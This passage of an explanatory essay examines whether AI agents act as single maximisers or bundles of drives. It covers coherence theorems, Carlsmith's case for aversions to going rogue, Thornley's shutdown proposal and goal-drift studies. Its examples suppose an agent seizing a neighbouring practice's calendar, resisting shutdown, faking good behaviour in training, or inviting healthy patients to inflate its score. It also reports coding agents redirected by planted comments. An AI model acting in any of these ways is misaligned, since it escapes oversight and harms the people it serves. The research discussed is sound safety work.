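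Anthropic has tried to influence which character emerges. In January 2026 it published a new version of Claude's *constitution*, a document of values and principles that it uses in training. Amodei says the constitution gives Claude general principles, with reasons and examples, instead of a long list of dos and don'ts. It also encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. Anthropic is thus trying to instil several values that work together as parts of one character.

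The reasons are meant to help the agent in situations that nobody listed. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's agent whether a symptom is serious. To be honest, the agent should tell her that it might be; to be kind, it should avoid frightening her; and to be cautious, it should leave the answer to a doctor. An agent that understands the purpose of each value may find a reply that satisfies all three, such as telling her plainly to see someone today. Amodei hopes that values taught this way will carry over to new situations better than separate rules would.

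He doesn't claim this removes every conflict. Developers may tell a model to avoid certain acts and also to obey humans, and the model may notice that many humans commit those acts. Amodei says it isn't clear how a model would resolve that contradiction, though a well-designed constitution should help it do so gracefully. He thought Anthropic could feasibly train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. He also wanted researchers to examine the model's internal workings, because a model that behaves well in familiar situations might not do so in new ones.

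### Refusing harmful actions for strange reasons

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI might be safe even if training leaves it with drives that are nothing like a person's. He wrote the essay, which is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, when he was about to join Anthropic.

Carlsmith isn't sure that AI drives will be so alien. Evolution couldn't make people pursue genetic fitness directly, because until recently they had no concept of it, whereas an AI model learns what honesty means early in its development. But he finds it plausible that a model's motives will be a strange tangle, and he accepts that letting such an AI optimise the world would probably end badly.

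Carlsmith argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go *rogue*, which for him includes resisting shutdown and seizing power. They don't need to like the future it would most prefer. The motives that matter most here are about actions more than outcomes. For example, a person who is honest in this sense refuses to lie now, even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. They aren't trying to minimise how many lies are told, even by themselves.

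Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a large mixture of preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI *some* reason to seize power but doesn't show that this reason will outweigh its reasons not to. The AI may dislike the methods, fear the consequences of failure, or be fairly content with what it can get by permitted means.

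An example with invented numbers shows how this works, although it puts the drives on a common scale that a real bundle might lack. Suppose the clinic's agent could fill more slots by taking over the calendar of the practice next door. The extra slots are worth 5 points to it. The risk of discovery counts for 3 points against the plan, and the agent's aversion to breaking into other people's systems counts for 20. The total is −18, so the agent leaves the calendar alone. If it becomes so good at hiding that the risk disappears, the total is still −15, and it still leaves the calendar alone.

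Carlsmith thinks an aversion like this could be slightly wrong and still work. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical lies, yet each can trust the other in nearly every real situation. The AI only needs to recognise and reject the dangerous options it actually meets.

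He compares this to recognising cats. An image classifier can identify cats in unfamiliar photographs while making some mistakes that no person would. Finding the most catlike image possible is a harder test, because the search would pick out any flaw in how the classifier identifies cats. An agent that rules out dishonest plans and then chooses among the rest on other grounds is doing something closer to recognising cats. Turner draws a similar distinction between using a judgement and searching for whatever scores highest on it. Carlsmith adds that even if an AI did look for the most schmonest action, that action might be odd without involving a seizure of power.

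He also thinks existing models give some reason for hope, since they often behave well in situations unlike their training. When he wrote, the power-seeking that researchers had seen mostly served recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal, but he warned that this could change quickly.

Carlsmith lists several ways his approach could fail. The most prominent is that an AI may find a harmful plan that its aversions don't cover. If the receptionist next door gives the clinic's agent her password, using it might not count as breaking in. The 20 points then disappear, and with no risk of discovery the plan is worth 5. If that route is blocked, the agent may find another. Carlsmith accepts that this problem could arise even in an AI with perfectly human moral rules, if it had enough ways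 to take power.

An aversion also has to be about the right strength. A large enough benefit will outweigh a weak one, while an absolute one may make the agent obsessed with avoiding any chance of a violation. The clinic's agent, for example, might refuse even to look up the other practice's opening hours. An aversion that covers only the agent's own lies also might not stop it from building another agent that lies.

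Some useful AI systems will have to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and each restriction makes that harder. The better such a system is at getting around obstacles, the more reliable its restrictions need to be. If its drives are alien, people will also find it harder to predict how the restrictions will apply in a new situation. A system might also behave well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to go rogue.

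Carlsmith is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, working where people have closed off most of the dangerous options. He hopes such systems could help researchers find better ways of shaping AI motives. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power if they have strange drives.

### Pursuing a goal without maximising anything

The researcher Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that behaviour can be directed at a goal without being utility maximisation. She describes a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire if this helped to keep the room at the right temperature.

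A clinic agent near the beginning of the spectrum might have thousands of simple rules. For example, if a patient cancels, it messages the next person on the list, and if that person doesn't reply within ten minutes, it messages the one after. Together the rules could keep the calendar nearly full for years. But the agent wouldn't think of falsifying attendance records unless one of its rules happened to lead it to do so, and nothing in the rules would prompt it to make its drives consistent.

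Such an agent is also less useful. If the booking software changed, the agent's rules might stop working, while an agent that searched for new ways to fill slots could adapt. The clinic would have a practical reason to prefer the agent that searches, even if it never wanted an agent with a single objective.

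## Whether consistent choice turns many drives into one objective

Omohundro argues that an agent wastes resources unless its choices fit a utility function. If he is right, a bundle of drives that stops wasting resources will turn into a single objective. Part of this argument holds up well, but the rest needs an assumption that a bundle of drives may not meet.

### What the axioms require

The standard result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result.) The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

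- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability between 0 and 100%.
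- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and another is bad enough to lose to Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. These utilities come from the agent's own preferences. If the clinic's agent likes a full week best and a week of closure least, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. If it is then indifferent between a half-full week and a gamble with a 70% chance of a full week and a 30% chance of closure, the half-full week has a utility of 0.7. Without completeness or continuity, there might be no gamble that matches the half-full week.

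*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that the theorem has nothing to do with losing money. Showing that an agent will suffer for breaking an axiom requires a separate argument about that axiom.

### Paying to go in circles

Philosophers call these *money-pump arguments*. The best known is against cyclic preferences, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) introduces it with a story set in 1955. A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title makes up for slightly lower pay. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up for a title. So he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. He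 now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

A candidate who knew which trades he would be offered could avoid this. He would see that once he held B, he would pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would mean ending up with A at extra cost. Since he prefers C to that, he would keep C.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean now tells the candidate that he can pay $20 immediately, keep A and go home. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in place of A for free, and if he refuses that, C in place of A. The candidate works backwards. He would accept C at the last step, because he prefers it to A. At the step before, he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the start, he is choosing between B and A minus $20, and he pays if he prefers A to B by more than $20. This time, looking ahead makes him pay to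 keep A, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

The argument assumes that the candidate decides at each step by comparing only the options he can still reach. If he could commit at the start to refusing everything, he would keep his $20. Gustafsson thinks this kind of resolve causes its own problems. But an agent that needs such a commitment to protect itself from its own preferences has a fairly good reason to change those preferences.

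### When drives add up to a weighted sum

Removing cycles is only one step towards a single objective. If the agent meets all four axioms, a theorem proved by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 shows how its objective must relate to its drives. Harsanyi's theorem was about a society and its members, but the mathematics is the same for an agent and its drives.

Suppose each drive ranks lotteries in a way that meets the axioms, so that each has a utility function of its own, and suppose the agent as a whole meets them too. Suppose also that the agent respects unanimity. If every drive is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent, and if one drive prefers X while none prefers Y, the agent prefers X. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference, the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of those of its drives, with positive weights:

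U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Suppose the clinic's agent has a drive to fill slots and a drive to placate patients. One calendar scores 4 for filling slots and 0 for placating patients, another scores 0 and 4, and a compromise scores 2 on each. Tossing a coin between the two lopsided calendars gives each drive an expected score of 2, the same as the compromise. Since both drives are indifferent between the coin toss and the compromise, the agent must be too.

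That rules out some plausible ways of balancing the drives. For example, an agent that judged each calendar by the lower of its two scores would give the compromise 2 and each lopsided calendar 0. It would therefore prefer the compromise to the coin toss, even though neither drive does. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the agent has to trade one drive's utility for another's at a constant rate. Each drive's utility can still include diminishing returns, as the logarithms did for paperclips and staples.

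Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the drives use the same probabilities and that the whole agent meets the axioms. An agent that meets the axioms already has a single objective, so the theorem doesn't show that a bundle of drives will become one. It does show that this objective includes every drive. But it doesn't determine the weights, and a drive with a small weight may still get nothing, like the parks that got no steel.

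### Options an agent cannot rank

The axiom that a bundle of drives is most likely to break is completeness. If the agent has no exchange rate between its drives, it may be able to rank two options only when one is at least as good for every drive and better for some. Here are three calendars for next week, scored for each drive:

| Calendar | Filling slots | Placating patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
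| A-minus | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it can't rank B against either of them. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap* and distinguishes it from indifference. An agent that added the scores would be indifferent between A and B, at 4 points each, so taking a point off A would make it prefer B. An agent with a preferential gap would still have no preference between them. Thornley's example is someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and who would find the choice no easier if the egg came with a dollar.

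An agent can pick an option without having a complete ranking, because it could toss a coin. A single toss wouldn't reveal whether the agent was indifferent between the options or hadn't ranked them against each other at all.

An agent with a gap can lose out if it swaps freely between options it can't rank. It could trade A for B, and then B for A-minus, which is worse than A. Thornley credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Unlike the job candidate, though, the agent has no preference for either swap, and a simple rule can prevent the loss.

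One such rule gives each drive a veto. The drive to fill slots blocks the swap from A to B because its score would fall from 3 to 1. If the agent held B instead, the drive to placate patients would block the swap to A-minus because its score would fall too.

Thornley proposes another rule, under which the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent may swap A for B, but because it has then turned down A, it later refuses A-minus and keeps B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. Thornley argues that an agent following this rule is safe from every money pump against completeness and never has to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.

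The rule requires the agent to consider options it can no longer reach, which Gustafsson's argument assumes a rational agent won't do. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what an advanced AI system will do. It doesn't seem hard to build a system that remembers the offers it has refused.

A more awkward problem is that the rule gradually makes the agent act as if it had ranked options that it hasn't. Once it has turned down A, it will reliably choose B over A-minus. After thousands of such decisions, it might act much like an agent with a complete ranking, and which ranking would depend on the order in which the offers happened to arrive.

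### Whether there are any coherence theorems

Thornley went through the "coherence theorems" that AI safety researchers cite and found none that proves, as those researchers have often written, that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else risk choosing a strategy worse than another it could have followed. The Dutch book arguments, for instance, show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding bad strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

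The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If it never loses money overall on a sequence of moves that ends where it began, its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof, but it rules out only cycles. As Shah himself noted, an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. The two ended up mostly agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

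### What a veto costs

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), which predates Thornley's essay, contains a general model based on vetoes. If an agent has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, then its preferences match those of a committee that makes a change only when the change leaves no member worse off. Each member has an ordinary utility function. In the calendar example, the committee needs two members, one for each drive.

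Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders accept only the deals they like, and the market leaves few chances for risk-free profit. But the market has no single utility function, because its behaviour at given prices depends on how wealth is spread among the traders. Wentworth guessed that people are also closer to committees than to single maximisers.

In 2023 he changed his mind, after Nate Soares persuaded him that committees waste opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells the argument. The calendars show the problem if the offers come in a different order. Suppose the agent holds A-minus and could swap it for B, then swap B for A. The drive to fill slots blocks the first swap, and the drive to placate patients would block the second. The vetoes that protected the agent earlier now leave it with A-minus when it could have had A.

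*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates its proposed solution with two people choosing a pizza topping. David gives mushroom 1 point, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

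Whether that helps them both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both simply give up their vetoes, David loses by it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have them draw lots when they sign. If John gives up his veto for certain and David has a one-in-three chance of losing his, they can expect to eat as much anchovy as before, with pepperoni in place of mushroom:

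| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's points | John's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do the three calendars. If the pattern never occurs, the agent's preferences already fit a utility function. So an agent that can bind or rewrite itself has a reason to keep filling the gaps in its preferences until it is a utility maximiser.

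The argument has two acknowledged weaknesses. David and John ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They also need to expect the same offers. If David expects far more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no odds that suit them both.

An agent that looks ahead may not need a contract. If it knows, as Thornley assumes, that A will be available after B, it can accept B in order to reach A. It only has to prefer A to its present calendar, A-minus, and it still has no ranking between A and B. The case for closing gaps is therefore stronger when an agent's drives react only to the current offer and someone who looks further ahead, such as a developer, adjusts them in advance.

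The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI agents easier to shut down. Suppose the clinic's agent is exactly indifferent between being turned off today and being turned off next week. One extra filled slot next week would then make it prefer staying on, and perhaps resist being turned off. If it had a preferential gap between the two options instead, the extra slot wouldn't make it prefer staying on. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that such a proposal must either get around their argument or fail.

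### Hunger and what counts as an outcome

A person chooses a sandwich over a novel at noon, when she is hungry. She chooses the novel over a nap at three, when she is well fed, and a nap over a sandwich at eleven at night, when she is tired. Her choices seem to go in a circle, like the job candidate's, but they form no cycle once her state is part of the outcome. She has then made three separate comparisons among six outcomes, such as preferring a sandwich when hungry to a novel when hungry. A utility function that gives 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each she passed over fits her choices perfectly.

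Wentworth uses the same method for choices that depend on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two outcomes, one for each route, removes the conflict. It also leaves those two outcomes unranked, because the traveller never gets to swap one for the other. Similarly, the woman never has to choose between a sandwich when hungry and a nap when tired. Including an agent's state in the outcome can turn an apparent cycle into an incomplete ranking, which a committee can represent.

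It is less clear when this description is fair. Suppose the clinic's agent gives a slot to an angry patient every morning and takes it back every night, and each change costs £1 in text messages. The £2 a day is wasted if the agent cares only about how next week's calendar turns out, but not if it cares about accommodating people while they are upset, and the list of changes would look the same in both cases.

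Gustafsson limits which outcomes count as different. He treats two outcomes as the same when a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. Without some such limit, he argues, any series of choices could count as consistent. For example, the job candidate could claim that keeping contract A after paying the dean was a different outcome from simply keeping it.

### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

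Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses this to object to the whole line of argument. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(*h*, *a*) that is 1 if the agent would take action *a* after *h*, everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step by acting as it would anyway, and would get less by acting differently, so it maximises U.

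A clinic agent that answered every patient with random letters would pass the test of consistent choice. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) discusses a similar case, a creature that only twitches. Neither needs to acquire resources or resist anyone. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right, although Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he had used.

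Predicting an agent's behaviour requires an extra assumption, made before seeing what it does, about what its utility function can depend on. Suppose the clinic's agent cares only about next week's calendar and the clinic's bank balance. Then moving the same booking back and forth at a cost of £2 a day is a mistake, and we can predict that a more capable version would stop. An observer might base such an assumption on the agent's training. If developers reward the agent for the calendar at the end of the week and penalise it for each message, agents that waste messages will score worse.

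Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, but that those reasons don't come from the theorems. Grace argues that coherence still exerts some force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that this force can act only on something that already has preferences to make consistent. Even then, the force may be weak.

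### Whether a real agent would avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales examines how this applies to future AI systems in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales rejects all three claims that the argument needs: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do.

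AI systems will arguably avoid exploitation because developers work hard to make them competent and keep the versions that do best, and an agent that people can trick into giving things away is less competent. But inconsistency may do little harm in practice, as Armstrong and colleagues observed of people. The clinic's agent might have cyclic preferences among three calendars, but if nobody ever offers it the calendars in the harmful order, removing the cycle would gain the clinic nothing.

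Bales disputes the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility by pointing to the continuity axiom. Even Gustafsson, who defends money pumps for the other three axioms, finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. For example, an agent might always give up one appointment slot to remove any risk of a patient dying, even a risk of one in a trillion. This breaks continuity, because no chance of death is small enough for the agent to accept in return for the slot. The agent may give up far too much for safety, but each trade does reduce the risk, so nobody has trapped it into a certain loss.

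Shah's construction shows that we can predict little about an agent if we know only that it maximises *some* utility function. Bales suggests that asking which goals an AI system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than looking for a formal model of how it decides.

These arguments imply that a real agent will probably stop choosing in cycles that leave it worse off if it has stable preferences about a limited set of outcomes, often faces situations where such cycles can occur, and can change how it chooses. It could do this by weighing its drives on one scale, giving each drive a veto, or remembering what it has turned down, but only weighing them on one scale clearly gives it a single objective. Researchers can find out how consistent a particular language model is only by testing its choices.

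## How the two kinds of agent behave, and how to predict them

A maximiser's choices depend only on its objective, its beliefs and the options it can find. If the clinic's agent maximises filled slots, it will treat an empty slot the same way whether the calendar shows it in red or grey, because the colour doesn't affect how many slots get filled. If the clinic blocks one way of filling slots, the agent will look for another, and it may find one that nobody at the clinic has thought of.

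The choices of an agent with a bundle of drives also depend on which drives the situation triggers. For example, red slots might trigger the drive to fill them while grey ones don't. The agent may switch between aims during the day, settle on compromises, or act differently depending on what it happens to read first.

Some of these signs are weaker evidence for a bundle than they look. A maximiser also compromises when its returns diminish, as the agent that split its steel between paperclips and staples did. It also changes course when it learns something, and what it has learned can depend on the order of events. The best evidence for a bundle is behaviour that changes in response to something that affects neither the outcomes nor what the agent knows about them.

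### Inviting patients who don't need care

Suppose next Tuesday afternoon has eight empty slots and nobody is on the waiting list. The agent discovers that healthy patients will come in if it invites them for a "routine review". This would add eight filled slots to its score, but each patient would lose part of an afternoon and be no healthier.

If the agent maximises filled slots, it will invite all eight. If it is a bundle, it might have a drive to fill any gap it sees in the calendar, a drive to placate whoever is writing to it, and a reluctance to go against a doctor's notes. It will probably send invitations while it is working from the calendar. With a patient's record open, and a note there that she needs no further visits, it may leave her alone. Four changes to the case would help to tell these agents apart:

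| Change | Maximiser of filled slots | Bundle of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty slots appear in grey instead of red | Invites the same patients | May invite fewer |
| The agent reads the doctors' notes before the calendar instead of after it | Invites the same patients | May invite fewer |
| The agent learns that reviews no longer count as filled slots | Stops inviting | May carry on while it can see gaps |
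| Reviews now need a doctor's approval | Looks for another way to fill the slots, such as splitting long appointments in two | May leave the slots empty |

A maximiser with a broader objective is harder to recognise. Suppose the agent gains 5 points for each filled slot and loses 1 point for every ten minutes of a patient's time that a needless visit takes up. It will invite only patients who would lose less than 50 minutes, which looks like a compromise between two drives. But its limit should be 50 minutes whatever is on the screen. If the limit is 50 minutes when the agent works from the calendar and 20 when it works from its inbox, it probably has no fixed exchange rate between slots and patients' time.

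A cosmetic change can alter what an agent does even when its objective stays the same, because the agent may overlook an option on a cluttered screen. An observer has to check that the agent noticed the same facts both times before concluding that its objective changed.

### One learner against four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built one agent with a single combined score and another with four separate needs. Both were given the same task on a small grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. Each agent had to keep four internal levels, comparable to an animal's water or blood sugar, near a target of 5. A level rose where its resource was plentiful and otherwise fell slowly, so an agent that stayed in one corner let the other three levels run down.

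One agent had a single learner, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of how far the four levels were from their targets. The other had four learners, each rewarded only for its own level. At every step, each of the four learners rated the possible moves, and the agent made the move with the highest total rating. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

Learning agents usually need a period of random moves at the start to find out what is around them. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted. The agent with four learners needed almost no random moves to match or beat the best single-learner agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also served as exploration for the others. When one need pulled the agent into a corner, the other three learners found out what was there.

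Halfway through the 30,000-step run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, higher than either agent had encountered. The agent with four learners kept its other three levels steady, but in the single-learner agent the change disrupted the other three, which did not clearly recover.

Part of that difference may come from the formula for the combined score, which is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four distances. If all four levels are 1 away from their targets, correcting one gives the single learner a reward of about 0.27. Once the fixed level is 15 away, the same correction gives it only about 0.002, because the largest distance dominates the score. A separate learner gets a reward of 1 in both cases. A single score that added up the four needs would have avoided this problem.

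The four-learner agent is also only partly a bundle of drives. It learned about each need separately, but it chose moves by adding the four learners' ratings, which ranked the moves on one scale. The experiment therefore supports keeping needs separate during learning but leaves open whether a capable agent would keep them separate when it acts. Dulberg and colleagues describe the grid as a toy environment. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), a later paper from the project, suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

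### Cheese and corners

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead, which its trainers hadn't intended. Mini and colleagues tried to predict which it would do. Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised the project.

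In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not seen, using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and both the straight-line and walking distances from the split to the cheese.

The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path. Cheese two squares away behind a wall can take thirty steps to reach. An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would go by the number of steps. This network apparently went for cheese that looked close, as it would if it had a drive triggered by sight. A maximiser that judged routes badly might do the same, so the result favours a bundle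 of drives without ruling out a single objective.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that, at one stage of its processing, 11 of the 128 grids of numbers tracked where the cheese was. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage was often enough to send the network towards a place the researchers had chosen. When they weakened its pursuit of cheese and strengthened its pull towards the corner at the same time, each change had its usual effect. This is easier to explain if the two tendencies have partly separate mechanisms.

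Editing the numbers gave only partial control. Some places remained hard to steer the network towards, and moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network tracked it too. Predictions based on the three distances were still wrong in more than one maze in six. The findings mostly held for over a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions, but these were all small and had the same design. Like the grid experiment, this is an early result on a small system. It shows that training on one reward *can* produce goals that depend on context, which gives shard theory some support, but it can't show how often this happens in large models.

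### Language models under pressure

A language model usually gets its goal as text, and other text can then draw it away from that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. They had each model manage a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced a choice between the two. They then gave the model news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change.

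A drift score of 0 means that the model invested as it did without the pressure, and 1 means the largest possible shift. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the models were also told that the assigned task was their "one and only goal".

This is weaker evidence of competing drives than it seems. An email from an unhappy investor may trigger a drive to be helpful, but it is also evidence about what the fund wants. A model whose single objective was to please its employer could reasonably change its investments after reading the email, and would have less reason to if it had been explicitly told to ignore everything else.

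Another test by Arike and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They told models to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions later, and then to switch. Most models drifted more the longer the profit phase had lasted, and they were worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it left a few unsold in the hardest conditions. Further tests suggested, but did not establish, that the models were partly copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. A maximiser of the stated goal would have no reason to do this, because past purchases don't affect which stocks are cleaner.

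Arike and colleagues warned that their test was too easy to compare future models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) soon confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, finding practically no drift over 30 steps in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several also strayed from the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it.

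Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its instructions to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. Mixtures of the two goals were extremely rare.

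There was a strong order effect and hardly any compromise, which fits neither of the simple pictures well. The context seems to have determined which goal a model adopted, and the model seems to have then pursued that goal single-mindedly. Someone who watched only the last ten steps might mistake the model for a maximiser and be wrong about what it would have done with a different history. The models may also simply have failed to notice the new instructions.

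In a hospital version of the test, Menon and colleagues told models to put insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones, while staff messages and simulated deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models largely kept to the insurance rule. If they had a drive to help the sickest patients, the instruction usually overrode it. A low drift score shows that a model follows instructions well, but in this case it also meant that dying patients waited behind healthier ones.

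The direction of the pressure can matter as much as its strength. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, then planted code comments that favoured the other value. In one experiment, the instruction was to skip a security check to save time. When the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the instruction to breaking it in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

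An observer who knew only the instruction would have predicted these runs badly. Knowing that the model also cared about security would have helped, but the observer would still have needed to know about the comments. A single objective with a large weight on security could produce the same behaviour if the comments convinced the model that the danger was real. Some comments mentioned auditors and legal penalties, so they carried information. Comments that made the same appeal without adding facts would be a better test of which kind of agent the model is.

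Saebo and colleagues also found agents breaking one instruction when no comments opposed it. Another AI model checked the transcripts for deliberate violations and found none in these cases, so the agents had probably broken the instruction through incompetence. Without that check, the violations would have looked like the result of a hidden drive.

### Forcing a choice between values

Some researchers skip the long simulation and directly ask models to choose between values. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which a model could not fully satisfy two values at once. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers rated how far the answers of twelve models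 favoured each value, from 0 to 6.

At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. Even models from the same company that share a published specification for their behaviour often disagreed. AI judges passed the answers of all five OpenAI models in 76% of randomly chosen cases, but in only 18% of cases where those five disagreed strongly.

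A list of values therefore predicts a model's behavior poorly unless it also specifies how much of one value the model should give up for another. But disagreement between models doesn't make any one of them a bundle of drives. A model that always put efficiency first would be easy to predict, even though it would often disagree with other models.

Testing whether a model keeps the same priorities requires asking it the same question in different settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models and over 1.2 million choices. It was partly a response to earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models and found that larger models were more consistent, even when the questions were translated or reworded. Trhlik and colleagues instead changed the task around the question, having the model choose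 while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

When the models compared countries on matters such as culture or democracy, 37% of the comparisons between two settings showed a statistically significant shift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least. This runs against the expectation that context matters less as models improve, but five models are too few to establish a trend. When the models chose between 50 outcomes, the ranking stayed broadly the same across settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed. The number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

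That is close to the test of the clinic agent's 50-minute limit, and the models failed it. The tasks themselves may have given the models a reason to choose differently. A video script is written in its presenter's voice, and a model trying to write a convincing one may choose what the presenter would choose. Even so, anyone who relied in one setting on exchange rates measured in another would have been badly wrong.

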